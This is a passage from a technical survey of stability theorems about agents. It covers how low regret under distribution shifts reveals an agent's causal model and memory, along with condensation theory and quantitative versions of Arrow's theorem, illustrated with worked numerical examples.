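Here the switch comes at 5/7, so the observer concludes that p = 7/10. The probabilities 0.7 and 0.1 and this switching point come from a worked example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025).

To find the probability of a dry lawn after rain, the observer makes it rain every night and mixes this with an intervention that dries the lawn. The agent now switches at 5/9, which gives a probability of 0.1. Since 0.1 differs from 0.7, there must be an arrow from rain to wetness.

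The observer can then work backwards to the probability of rain, r. When nobody controls the rain, the lawn is dry with probability 0.7(1 − r) + 0.1r. The observer finds by the same kind of test that this equals 0.52, so r is 0.3. The general proof also starts with the variables in the utility function and works back one cause at a time. The observer never needs to see the rain or the lawn, only the agent's guesses. These serve the same purpose as the earlier bets on a count.

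### How regret blurs the switch

Near the switching point a wrong guess costs little. At proportion q, the two guesses differ in expected score by |2pq − 1|. An agent with regret of at most δ can make either guess when this is at most δ, so its switch can lie anywhere from q*(1 − δ) to q*(1 + δ). The observer's estimate of p then lies between

p/(1 + δ) and p/(1 − δ).

For δ = 0.01 the range is 0.693 to 0.707, and for δ = 0.05 it is 0.667 to 0.737. For small δ the error is at most about pδ. If the agent switches back and forth within the blurred range, the observer can estimate q* as Richens and Everitt do, by drawing many values of q at random and taking the share of "wet" guesses.

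The error is proportional to δ because expected utility is linear in q. The loss from a wrong guess therefore grows linearly with distance from the switch on either side, as it does near the corner of a linear program.

The constant depends on the environment and is larger for more distant causes. With δ = 0.01, the observer's estimate of r can be off by 0.02, because it combines three imprecise measurements and divides by 0.6, the effect of rain on the lawn. If rain lowered the chance of a dry lawn only from 0.7 to 0.6, the divisor would be 0.1 and the estimate could be off by 0.13. Each step further back in a chain of causes adds another such division. The theorem excludes environments where the divisor is exactly zero but still covers those where it is close to zero, so no single constant works for every environment. Bounds on wrong actions have the same problem when actions are nearly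 tied.

The observer can also miss weak arrows. If rain changed the chance of a dry lawn only from 0.70 to 0.69, the ranges of the two estimates would overlap at δ = 0.01 and the observer couldn't tell whether the arrow exists. Richens and Everitt include an arrow only when the ranges don't overlap, so the recovered diagram never contains a false arrow but may lack some true ones.

This is very close to the form of a stability theorem. The deficit is the largest regret under any shift, the distance is the largest error in a probability, and the rate is linear. Setting δ = 0 gives the exact theorem, but it doesn't give exact recovery when the goals have a fixed depth. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that a model with small errors is enough to choose policies whose regret is at most proportional to those errors. For example, an agent that plans with p = 0.69 instead of 0.7 loses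 at most 0.015 on any of the mixtures with the hose.

The exactness comes from allowing infinitely many mixtures. If the agent had zero regret, but only on mixtures where q is a multiple of 0.1, the observer would learn only that the switch lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and so that p is between 0.625 and 0.714.

In simulations, fairly large regret had surprisingly little effect on accuracy. Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and had the simulated agents choose at random whenever the regret bound allowed both decisions. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the observer still identified the correct causal structure about 90% of the time.

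### Decisions that change the environment

The lawn guesser doesn't affect the lawn, but most agents affect their environments. Ceriscioli (2026) remarks in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* that excluding such effects restricts the theorem to a very limited set of tasks. Richens and Everitt assumed there were no such effects mainly to simplify their proofs, and expected that others could remove the assumption.

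In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model of their environment, even when their actions change that environment. Under certain conditions, one robust agent reveals enough for an observer to work out the best policies for all the other agents in the same environment.

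Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper gives an algorithm based on the same switching points and states the assumptions it needs. The observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else causes those variables, and the probabilities involved. In one example, an agent controls a sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and rain and the sprinkler both affect the lawn. The observer can recover how rain depends on the month, but must already know how the lawn responds to rain and the sprinkler. In tasks with many steps, this requirement covers only effects within a single step, so the observer can still learn how an action changes the next state.

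The workshop paper covers only optimal agents and describes the extension to agents with some regret as work in progress. The blurring calculation probably carries over, because the expected utility of each decision is still linear in q.

### Good behaviour in one environment

An observer who has watched an agent in only one environment knows much less. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what such an observer can predict about the agent's choices after a shift. They assume that the agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment.

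In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the original environment, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that guarantees good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree perfectly with everything seen so far. One predicts that A will work for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%, while the other predicts 40% for A and 80% for B. The AI could be using either model, so nobody can tell from its past behaviour which treatment it will choose.

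Nobody has seen how the 60% of patients whose blood pressure wasn't good respond to the treatments once a drug has corrected it. Among the other 40%, A always worked and B worked half the time, which gives A an advantage of 0.2 over the whole population. The unseen cases can add anything from −0.6 to 0.6, so the AI may believe A's overall advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If 90% of the original patients had had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the range would be 0.35 to 0.55, and the observer could be sure the AI would choose A.

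Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision in this way. They also prove that watching the agent in more environments tightens the bounds. But if the agent knows only that something about blood pressure will change, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, no matter how much past behaviour they have seen.

Their results also have approximate versions. If the AI's model may differ from the observed probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the range for A's advantage widens from [−0.4, 0.8] to about [−0.55, 0.88]. If the AI reliably prefers the better treatment only when its advantage exceeds some margin, the observer can rule out the worse treatment only when the whole range lies above that margin.

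For a stability theorem, this means that zero regret in one environment doesn't bound the distance between the agent's causal model and the true one. Robustness to shifts does bound the model's error about interventions, but it doesn't settle counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular patient who recovered with A would have recovered with B.

### How many shifts?

The theorem of Richens and Everitt requires a great deal of robustness. A yes-or-no variable has four simple interventions (leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or swap the two), so ten such variables have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations before counting mixtures. The proof needs only enough of them to find the probability of each variable for every setting of the others, which takes 5,120 tests for ten variables but about 16 billion for thirty. The running time of Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm also grows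 exponentially with the number of variables. Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of tests. If the observer already knows which three variables directly cause each of the thirty, 240 tests are enough.

An agent usually has to find out for itself what has changed. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent that can manage without a description of the shift could ignore one if given it, so the undescribed case requires all the knowledge that the described case does. This is correct, but the premise of low regret is much harder to satisfy without a description. A lawn guesser that doesn't know whether someone has covered the lawn or hosed it must behave the same way in both cases, so its regret is at least 0.28 in one of them.

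With more experience, an agent may be able to infer the shift. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that keeps probabilities for both the current state and the shift it might be facing. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that near-optimal agents need some record of this kind. If two versions of an environment require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that state with different memories in each. For example, suppose every near-optimal agent reaches the state, a wrong action there adds 0.2 to the agent's loss, and its total loss in either version is at most 0.01. Ignoring discounting, the agent takes a wrong action at most 5% of the time in each version, so the total variation distance between its memory distributions in the two versions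 is at least 0.9.

Checking the premise for a real system would be difficult even with perfect descriptions of the shifts, because the tester needs to know the best achievable score under each one. The tester could find that score by covering and hosing the lawn and trying both guesses, but those experiments would reveal the causal probabilities without the agent. The theorem is more useful when there is some other reason to trust the agent, or in a simulator, where every variable is easy to change.

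There is also evidence that training such an agent is hard. According to *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensor readings is practically intractable when the learner can make only a limited number of interventions. Some changes, such as the arrival of a new variable or a change in which patients come to the hospital, also aren't interventions on the existing variables.

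Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, though they don't prove how much. A tester could draw shifts at random from a large family and measure the agent's average regret, but an agent with low average regret might still fail on the few shifts that reveal a particular arrow.

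## What low average regret requires of memory

Nayebi proves a series of theorems that assume only low average regret, all based on one formula for a bet. Some of them are about the agent's memory, so they are among the few results that use an agent's performance to show something about its internal structure.

### Margins

Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether some event will happen. The *margin* m is the distance between the event's probability and ½, so the better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its chance of winning is

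V = (1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.

The best possible chance is V* = ½ + m, so the regret is

δ = 1 − V/V* = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

If the event has a probability of 75%, then m is 0.25 and the factor multiplying w is 2/3. An agent with a regret of at most 0.05 therefore makes the wrong bet with probability at most 0.075. If the event has a probability of 51%, the two bets are almost equally good and the factor is only 0.039, so an agent could always make the wrong bet and still have a regret below 0.05. At exactly even odds, all behaviour has zero regret.

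When regret is averaged over many bets, Nayebi sets aside the bets with a margin below some threshold γ. Let c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), and let Q be the share of bets with a margin of at least γ. If the average regret over all bets is δ̄, the agent's average probability of being wrong on the large-margin bets is at most δ̄/(Q·c(γ)). For example, if half the bets have a margin of at least 0.25 and the average regret is 5%, the agent gets at most 15% of that half wrong on average.

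Large margins aren't enough if they all favor the same answer, because an agent can do very well by always betting "yes" on events that nearly always happen, without distinguishing anything. For the results on hidden states, Nayebi therefore also assumes that a confident "yes" and a confident "no" are each the right answer reasonably often.

### Transition probabilities from average regret

Nayebi first applies the formula to the bets that Richens and colleagues introduced, which are on the number of successes in N attempts. An optimal agent makes the high bet (more than k successes) for every k below the median number of successes, and the low bet for every other k. So the observer can estimate the median by counting the high bets or, if the agent randomizes, by adding up their probabilities. Subtracting ½ from this estimate and dividing by N gives an estimate of the transition probability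 P. With P = 0.3 and N = 50, an optimal agent makes the high bet 15 times, so the estimate of P is 0.29.

Now suppose the regret, averaged over all transitions and all values of k, is at most δ̄. The average error of the estimates is then at most

t/√N + δ̄/c(γ), where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)),

plus a remainder of order 1/N. The t/√N term covers the values of k near the median, where margins are small and regret reveals little. With γ = 0.25, an average regret of 1% and 5,000 attempts, the bound is about 0.04.

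More attempts shrink the t/√N term but not the other term. Greater depth can compensate for regret when regret is low on every goal, but not when only the average is low. With 5,000 attempts there are 5,001 values of k, and an agent can fail almost completely on 50 of them with an average regret of 1%. Those 50 failures can move the observer's estimate by 0.01. With more attempts, the agent can fail on proportionally more values of k at the same average regret, so this error remains.

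Averaging over transitions causes a bigger problem in large environments. With 1,000 states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so the average transition probability is 0.001. For a transition with probability P, an agent that always makes the low bet is wrong on about a fraction P of the values of k. Its average regret is therefore only about 0.1%, although its choices contain no information about the environment. An average regret of 1% would be worthless as evidence here. A tester could do better by testing only transitions that are reasonably likely.

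Even exact transition probabilities don't answer every causal question. In Nayebi's example, a hidden fair coin affects the next state. A lamp and a switch can illustrate this. Heads might light the lamp whatever the switch position, or heads might light it when the switch is down and tails when the switch is up. Either way, the lamp comes on half the time in each switch position, so no bet can distinguish the two cases. But if the switch was down and the lamp came on, the coin landed heads. Had the switch been up, the lamp would still have come on in the first case but not in the second.

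Each attempt shows the result of only one action, and what another action would have led to is a counterfactual question. An agent could be optimal on every one of these bets and have no view on that question. The problem does not arise if the environment is deterministic, because the transition probabilities then fix what every action would have led to.

### Predictions when the state is hidden

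A robot in front of a closed door may be unable to see whether the door is locked. Different hidden states can produce the same observations, so low regret doesn't in general determine the hidden states or the transitions between them. Nayebi therefore defines a world model for this setting in terms of what the agent will observe. A *test* is a sequence of actions and a set of results, such as pushing the door and seeing it open. The agent's *history*, which is everything it has observed and done so far, determines the probability that each test succeeds. The *predictive state* is the list of these probabilities for some family of tests.

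The betting formula still applies, so when a test has a large margin, an agent with low average regret usually bets on the likelier side. But an observer can't recover the predictive state from these bets, even if the agent is optimal. Suppose a signal that the robot hasn't yet seen is stuck on green with probability r, where r is above ½, and otherwise stuck on red. The robot can't change the signal, so its future observations will be all green or all red. It should bet on the set of results named by a test if that set includes the all-green sequence, and against it otherwise. An optimal robot therefore makes the same bets whether r is 0.6 or 0.9.

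Betting on a count doesn't help here. It worked for visible states because the agent could return to the same state and get a fresh random result each time, but a stuck signal shows the same colour all 50 times the agent looks at it.

### Bets against a lottery

Nayebi solves this by offering the agent K choices, each between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. The values of λ are 1/(2K), 3/(2K) and so on, up to (2K−1)/(2K), so for K = 10 they run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. If the test succeeds with probability p, an optimal agent prefers it to every lottery with λ below p. The observer's estimate p̂ is the share of lotteries that the agent turns down in favour of the test, or the average probability of turning them down if the agent randomizes.

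Choosing wrongly at λ lowers the chance of winning by |p − λ|. If the estimate is off by e, then the agent's wrong choices must cover at least a share e of the lotteries, and they cost least if those are the lotteries closest to p. When the lotteries are very closely spaced, the losses on this share run evenly from 0 to e, so the average loss over all the lotteries is e · e/2. With only K lotteries, the spacing can reduce this by at most 1/(8K²). Regret is the loss divided by the best chance of winning, so it is never smaller than the loss. Therefore

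average regret ≥ ½(p̂ − p)² − 1/(8K²).

With K = 10 and an average regret of 0.01, the mean squared error is at most 0.0225, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15. The mean is over histories and tests, so individual predictions can be off by more than 0.15.

The correction for spacing is necessary. If p is 0.55, the agent can choose either way at λ = 0.55 without regret, and the estimate is off by 0.05 in both cases. With K = 1 the only lottery is a coin toss, and the bound for an agent with zero regret is ½, which matches the example of the stuck signal.

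As K grows, the bound approaches √(2δ̄). This is a full stability theorem, in which average regret is the deficit, root-mean-square prediction error is the distance, and the rate is a square root with constant √2. A better rate is impossible. Suppose p is 0.7 but an agent acts as though it were 0.5. It wrongly takes the lotteries at 0.55 and 0.65, losing 0.15 + 0.05 in total. The average loss over ten lotteries is 0.02, which is exactly half the squared prediction error, 0.2².

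The square root comes from averaging regret across lotteries. If an agent never randomizes and its regret is at most δ on every lottery, it can choose wrongly only where λ is within δ of p, so with many lotteries the error is at most about δ. A worst-case regret of 1% therefore limits the error to about 0.01, while an average regret of 1% allows an error of 0.14. But a low worst-case regret is much harder to achieve. The agent that mistakes 0.7 for 0.5 has an average regret of 2.9% and a worst-case regret of 21%.

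By repeating this procedure, an observer can recover predictions for one test and one history at a time. Nayebi also shows how to recover a compact rule for updating the predictions after each new observation, assuming that a few core tests determine all the others linearly. This requires far lower regret, because the observer has to invert a matrix of estimated probabilities, which can magnify small errors. Suppose there are ten core tests, four actions and five possible observations, and ten histories each make a different core test certain and the rest impossible. The theorem then requires an average regret below about 0.006%.

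### Histories that memory must keep apart

Suppose the robot is back at its closed door. Pushing works with probability 0.1 if it has seen somebody lock the door, and with probability 0.9 if it has seen somebody unlock it. The robot now sees the same thing in both cases. If its memory is the same too, it must bet on the door opening with the same probability q in both. It then makes the wrong bet with probability q after the locking and 1 − q after the unlocking, which averages to one half. By the betting formula with a margin of 0.4, its average regret over the two cases is at least 44%.

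Nayebi's memory theorem generalizes this. Draw two histories that end in the same observation, and draw a test. Let A be the probability that the agent's memory is the same after both histories even though the test calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. Then

average regret ≥ A · c(γ)/2.

With an average regret of 1% and γ = 0.4, A is at most 2.25%.

The theorem supports a conclusion about the inside of the agent because the agent can't act on a past that has left no trace. Since the two doors look alike, any difference in behaviour must come from something the agent has stored. (If the robot had chalked a mark on the locked door, the doors would no longer look alike.) The theorem doesn't specify the trace's form. A recording of everything the robot has seen would satisfy it, and so would a table that lists a bet for every possible recording.

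It also covers only distinctions that affect choices in the tests. When betting at even odds that the door will open, the robot doesn't have to remember whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9, but it does if the alternative to that bet is a lottery ticket that wins 75% of the time.

Nayebi further concludes that if the tests fall into separate groups, the memory must keep the distinctions that each group needs, though not necessarily in separate places. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. The guarantee is weak for small groups, because a group with 5% of the tests can have twenty times the overall regret. For such a group, an overall regret of 1% guarantees only that A is at most 45%. Nayebi also concludes that if the best bet depends on some lasting condition, such as whether the battery is low, the memory must track that condition. Nayebi compares variables of this kind to functional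 primitives of emotion, but makes no claim about subjective experience.

### A fork with reversed controls

Nayebi's theorems need an agent that answers explicit bets. Yamin and colleagues get a similar result for ordinary goals. As the previous section described, if two versions of an environment require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that state with different memories. The full bound also depends on how likely the agent is to reach the state and how late it gets there. For each version, let

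η = loss / (reach × discount × gap),

where "loss" is how far the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible, "reach" is the least probability with which a near-optimal agent gets to the state at the relevant time, "discount" is the weight on rewards at that time, and "gap" is the least that a wrong action there can cost. The total variation distance between the agent's memories in the two versions is at least 1 minus the two values of η.

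The proof treats the agent's action as a guess about the version. If the agent takes the right action with probability at least 1 − η in each version, its memory must contain enough information to guess the version with at least that probability. For a loss of 0.01, a gap of 0.2, a reach of ½ and a discount of 1% per step, the distance is at least 0.78 for a decision after 10 steps. For a decision after 200 steps, the bound is zero because discounting makes the decision matter too little.

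Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid called ForkWorld. An agent walks down a corridor to a fork and must then reach the top or the bottom end, depending on its goal. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped without the agent being told. A deterministic agent without memory always presses the same button at the fork for a given goal, so it can succeed under only one of the two control settings.

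They trained each kind of agent eight times. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the version from the agent's internal activity when it returned to the fork after trying one arm. They also trained a small network, the decoder, to predict the agent's next position from that activity and the chosen action.

| Agent | Success rate | Version identified on return to the fork | Decoder errors at the fork | Errors when ignoring the agent's activity |
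|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Sees last three positions and two actions | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent network, positions only | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent network, positions and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |

The agents without memory succeeded less than the 50% of the time they could have by always choosing the same button, because they often dithered at the fork until time ran out. When told which version they were in, a memoryless network succeeded every time but a recurrent network succeeded only 78% of the time, so the other recurrent networks' failures were probably due more to training difficulties than to a lack of information.

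The classifier did no better than chance on an agent's first arrival at the fork, since nothing in the corridor reveals the version. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to any of these agents. It measures loss against an agent that knows the version and so passes the fork only once. An agent that has to try one direction first loses about 0.04 in one of the versions, but the theorem allows only about 0.01, which is half the loss from the least harmful wrong action at the fork, waiting there for one step. The reasoning still explains the later visits, because an agent that returns to the fork and presses the same button again has learned nothing from its mistake.

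Yamin and colleagues also prove that if an agent's memory is enough to estimate the values of a suitable set of goals to within some error, a decoder can compute the local transition probabilities from that memory to within about twice that error. The suitable goals are ones whose values are themselves predictions about the next state, so the assumption is already close to the conclusion. Low regret alone doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. Among the experiment's agents with memory, those with the highest success rate had the smallest improvement in decoder error.

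### Whether two good memories agree

Two agents with low regret must both remember what the tests require, and Nayebi asks when this makes their memories equivalent. Each history has a list that marks a test "yes" if its probability is at least ½ + γ, "no" if it is ½ − γ or below, and "undecided" otherwise. Nayebi assumes that each agent's memory is minimal, so that two histories with the same list lead to the same memory. Nayebi also assumes that whenever two lists differ, some tests are marked "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Under these assumptions, if both agents' regret goes to zero, each agent's memory corresponds exactly to the list, so each memory determines the other.

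Nayebi states this corollary only for vanishing regret, but an approximate version follows quickly from the memory theorem. Suppose that whenever two lists differ, at least a share β of the tests call for opposite confident bets. An agent with average regret δ₁ then merges two histories with different lists in at most 2δ₁/(β·c(γ)) of the pairs, and similarly for an agent with regret δ₂. Since neither agent separates histories with the same list, the share of pairs that one agent merges and the other separates is at most

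2(δ₁ + δ₂)/(β · c(γ)).

If β = 0.1, γ = 0.25 and each agent has a regret of 0.1%, the agents disagree about at most 6% of pairs. If each has a regret of 1%, the bound is 60%, which isn't much use.

This version allows some regret, but it still requires memory to be exactly or nearly minimal. Low regret doesn't make memory minimal. If one robot also counts its steps, its memory may differ between almost any two histories, yet it makes exactly the same bets. So two equally good agents can have very different memories unless something, such as a penalty for storage, discourages them from keeping what they don't need.

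### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025), which is about ways of organizing data rather than agents that act, includes such a cost. *Condensation* (2025), an introduction to the theory, uses the example of an information desk. The desk's notebooks contain the answers to a fixed list of questions, and each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The cost is the total length of the notebooks fetched, which on average can't be less than the information in the answers. If the average cost equals this minimum for every possible set of questions, the notebooks are a *perfect condensation*.

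In an example from *Elementary condensation* (2026), a coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words on that topic. The perfect condensation has a 1-bit notebook for the topic, with all three tags, and a 1-bit notebook for each word. If each word has a 2-bit notebook instead, the topic is stored in all of them, so a visitor who asks about two words gets 4 bits when the answers contain only 3, a deficit of 1 bit.

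Eisenstat proves that two nearly perfect condensations of the same data must approximately correspond. With only two questions, the proof is short and gives an explicit constant. Suppose each of two agents has one notebook for each question and another shared between the questions, called Λ for one agent and Λ′ for the other. Suppose also that, for every set of questions, each agent uses at most ε bits more than the minimum.

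When a visitor asks only one question, any information in the fetched notebooks that doesn't follow from the answer is surplus. So either answer alone is enough to work out Λ′, except for at most ε bits. When a visitor asks both questions, anything the two answers have in common that isn't in Λ appears twice, so this can't exceed ε bits either. Now take whatever is in Λ′ but not in Λ. Apart from at most 2ε bits, it follows from each of the two answers, so it is something they have in common beyond Λ, and there are at most ε bits of that. Hence

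H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ 3ε,

where the left side is the average information in Λ′ that somebody who has read Λ still lacks. The same holds with the agents exchanged. This is a stability theorem with a linear rate. The shared notebooks in this case are closely related to the natural latents of Wentworth and Lorell.

With more questions, the tags can overlap in complicated ways, and information can move between notebooks with similar tags. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat informally describes conditions under which the agents' notebooks should still match one to one: each agent has a limited number of notebooks, enough of the relevant answers determine each notebook, and no two notebooks have nearly the same tags. Eisenstat's example is a set of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice. The biases are the right notebooks if each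 die contributes to many observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones.

If some notebooks do have similar tags, a few of one agent's notebooks together determine each of the other's, but there may be no one-to-one match. This happens with a random walk, such as the running total of a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. One agent might summarize the walk by recording its height at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on, while the other cuts it at slightly different places. Neither way of cutting is better, and none of one agent's records matches any of the other's.

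Some data have no good condensation. An example is two independent coin tosses and a third bit that records whether they match. Any two of the three bits are independent, so a shared notebook would be empty, and a visitor who asks for all three gets 3 bits. But the three answers contain only 2 bits of information, because any two determine the third.

The correspondence also depends on what the agents are asked. Eisenstat's theorem compares two ways of organizing the same variables, so it doesn't explain why two agents would divide the world into the same questions. The theory also ignores how much computation is needed, so a clerk may need a very long time to turn a short notebook into an answer. Finally, it assumes efficient storage, which good performance doesn't guarantee. An agent can have zero regret while keeping everything in one enormous notebook, which can be far from a good condensation.

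It isn't yet clear how well trained networks meet the premise. *Elementary condensation* computes the score for features extracted from small language models, including GPT-2. On the openings of children's stories, a method that looks for rarely active features scored better than one that looks for the directions of greatest variation, but it scored worse on a task that involved remembering which of 50 words came first. These experiments don't test whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts, which is what Eisenstat's theorem predicts. One could test this by training the same feature-finding method twice from different random starting points and comparing the results.

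## Nearly consistent preferences and nearly maximized utility

The results so far concern what an agent knows and remembers. Arguments that a capable agent must also have something like a goal usually start from its preferences. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities, by the expected value of some utility function if its preferences meet four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness), its preferences must never go round in a circle (transitivity), and it must not treat any outcome as infinitely better than another (continuity). If it prefers A to B, it must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C (independence).

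Kwa asked what happens if an agent satisfies these axioms only approximately. The answer depends on how we count violations and how we measure closeness to utility maximization. Suppose an agent compares 99 options in pairs, and the options form 33 groups of three. The agent ranks the groups consistently, but within each group it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Only 33 of the 156,849 triples are circular (0.02%), and reversing 33 of the 4,851 comparisons (0.7%) gives a consistent ranking. By either count the agent is almost consistent, but a trader who finds one circular triple can lead the agent around it forever, charging a penny per swap, so the agent's potential loss is unlimited.

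There is an elementary stability theorem for the independence axiom, though none of the works below contains it. Suppose an agent gives every lottery a value and chooses the lottery with the highest one, so it satisfies completeness and transitivity exactly. Suppose its value for any mixture of two lotteries is also within ε of the average of their values, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. If an outcome's utility is the agent's value for getting it with certainty, then the agent's value for a lottery over two outcomes is within ε of the lottery's expected utility. A lottery over four outcomes is a mixture of two such lotteries, so the error is at most 2ε, and with eight outcomes it is at most 3ε. In general, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. The expected utility of the lottery the agent chooses can fall short of the best available by at most twice the error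 bound. If ε is 0.01 and there are eight outcomes, the shortfall is at most 0.06.

### Three options and a voting rule

The best-developed stability theorem about consistency concerns transitivity, and the agent in it is an electorate. Each of n voters ranks options A, B and C. The electorate then decides between A and B, between B and C, and between C and A by applying the same voting rule f to the votes on each pair. A vote is +1 if it favours the first option of the pair and −1 otherwise. No voter casts three equal votes, because those preferences would form a cycle rather than a ranking. The rule is *balanced* if half of all vote patterns produce each result, and *odd* if reversing every vote reverses the result.

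Majority preferences can be cyclic even when no voter's preferences are. Suppose three voters cast the votes (+, +, −), (+, −, +) and (−, +, +), where the signs show whether a voter prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The majority then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the only voting rules that never produce a cycle are those that always copy one voter's preferences or always reverse them.

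As Mossel (2009) points out in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, if all rankings are equally likely, Arrow's theorem guarantees only that circles occur under other rules with probability at least 6⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of voters. For ten voters, that is about one in 60 million. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a large electorate could almost always avoid circles without having a dictator. In 2002 Gil Kalai proved that this is impossible under a balanced rule.

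Kalai's proof writes the rule as a sum of products of votes. For majority rule with three voters,

f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Every rule has exactly one formula of this kind, with a term for each group S of voters. The coefficient f̂(S), called a Fourier coefficient, measures how closely the result follows the product of that group's votes. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so f̂(S)² is the share of the rule's weight on S. Majority rule among three voters has a quarter of its weight on each voter and a quarter on all three together, while a dictatorship has all its weight on one voter.

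O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give a short derivation of Kalai's formula. If the three results are a, b and c, then 3/4 − (ab + bc + ca)/4 is 0 when all three are equal and 1 otherwise, so its average is the chance of a consistent outcome. A voter with a random ranking casts opposite votes on any two pairs with probability 2/3, so the product of the two votes averages −1/3. Voters are independent, so for a group of |S| voters the corresponding average is (−1/3)^|S|, and products from two different groups average zero. Hence

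chance of a consistent outcome = 3/4 − (3/4)·Σ(−1/3)^|S| f̂(S)².

For majority rule with three voters, the single voters together add 3/16 to the first term and the group of three adds 1/144, for a total of 17/18. Counting gives the same answer, because 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 1/18, produce a cycle.

### From rare circles to a near-dictator

Let W be the total weight on single voters. That weight raises the chance of consistency by W/4. The remaining weight raises it by at most (1 − W)/36, which happens when it is all on groups of three. The chance is therefore at most 7/9 + 2W/9. If circles occur with probability ε, it follows that

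W ≥ 1 − 4.5ε.

For majority rule with three voters, ε is 1/18 and W is 3/4, exactly the bound.

The Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem shows that the weight can't be spread over many voters. Let L = Σ aᵢxᵢ be the part of the formula that involves single voters. If W is 1, then f = L, so L² always equals 1. Multiplying out L² gives terms 2aᵢaⱼxᵢxⱼ, which change with the votes unless every product aᵢaⱼ is zero, so only one coefficient can be nonzero. If W is merely close to 1, then L² is nearly constant, so the products must be small and one voter has almost all the weight. The hard part is showing that the argument still holds despite rare vote patterns that make L very large.

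For this setting, *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) concludes that the rule agrees with one voter, or with the reverse of one voter, on all but a fraction O(ε) of vote patterns, where the constant doesn't depend on the number of voters. This is a stability theorem with a linear rate, and no better rate is possible. For example, a rule that lets one voter decide unless ten others all disagree differs from a dictatorship in 0.098% of vote patterns and produces a circle with probability 0.094%.

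Majority rule in a very large electorate produces a cycle with a probability of about 8.8%. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), balanced rules under which every voter has very little influence can't achieve a lower probability in the limit.

The "voters" can also be criteria inside one agent. Someone looking for a flat might rank flats by price, size and noise, then compare each pair of flats by applying a rule to those rankings. If the rule is balanced and almost never produces circles on random rankings, one criterion almost always decides. A utility maximizer can weigh all the criteria and still be consistent, but only by using how much cheaper one flat is than another, and the theorem's rules use only which one is cheaper.

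### Different rules for different questions

If each pair can have its own rule, there are more ways to avoid circles. For example, an electorate could always put A first and choose between B and C by majority. Mossel lists all the rules that never produce a circle, then proves that any rule that rarely produces one is close to a rule on the list. His theorem guarantees a distance of about ε if the probability of a circle is below exp(−C/ε²¹). Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, raised this threshold to Cε³ and showed that the cube is necessary, up to logarithmic factors. The guaranteed distance thus shrinks only as the cube root of the probability.

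Keller's example shows where the cube comes from. Suppose B always beats A. Suppose also that B beats C and C beats A unless an unusually large majority votes the other way, which happens 1% of the time for each pair. A circle requires both upsets at once. Voters who favour one upset tend to oppose the other, so in a large electorate both happen only about three times in a million. But the nearest rule that never produces a circle differs from this one 1% of the time.

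*Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) extends the theorem to yes-or-no questions with any logical connection between them. It also describes a case where the obvious version fails. A committee votes on whether P is true, whether Q is true, and whether at least one of them is false. If it has to use the same rule for all three questions, only dictatorships are always consistent. The committee could instead use a rule that depends on how many members vote yes. If at most 60% do, the answer is yes only if the first two members both vote yes. If more than 60% do, the answer is yes if either of the first two does.

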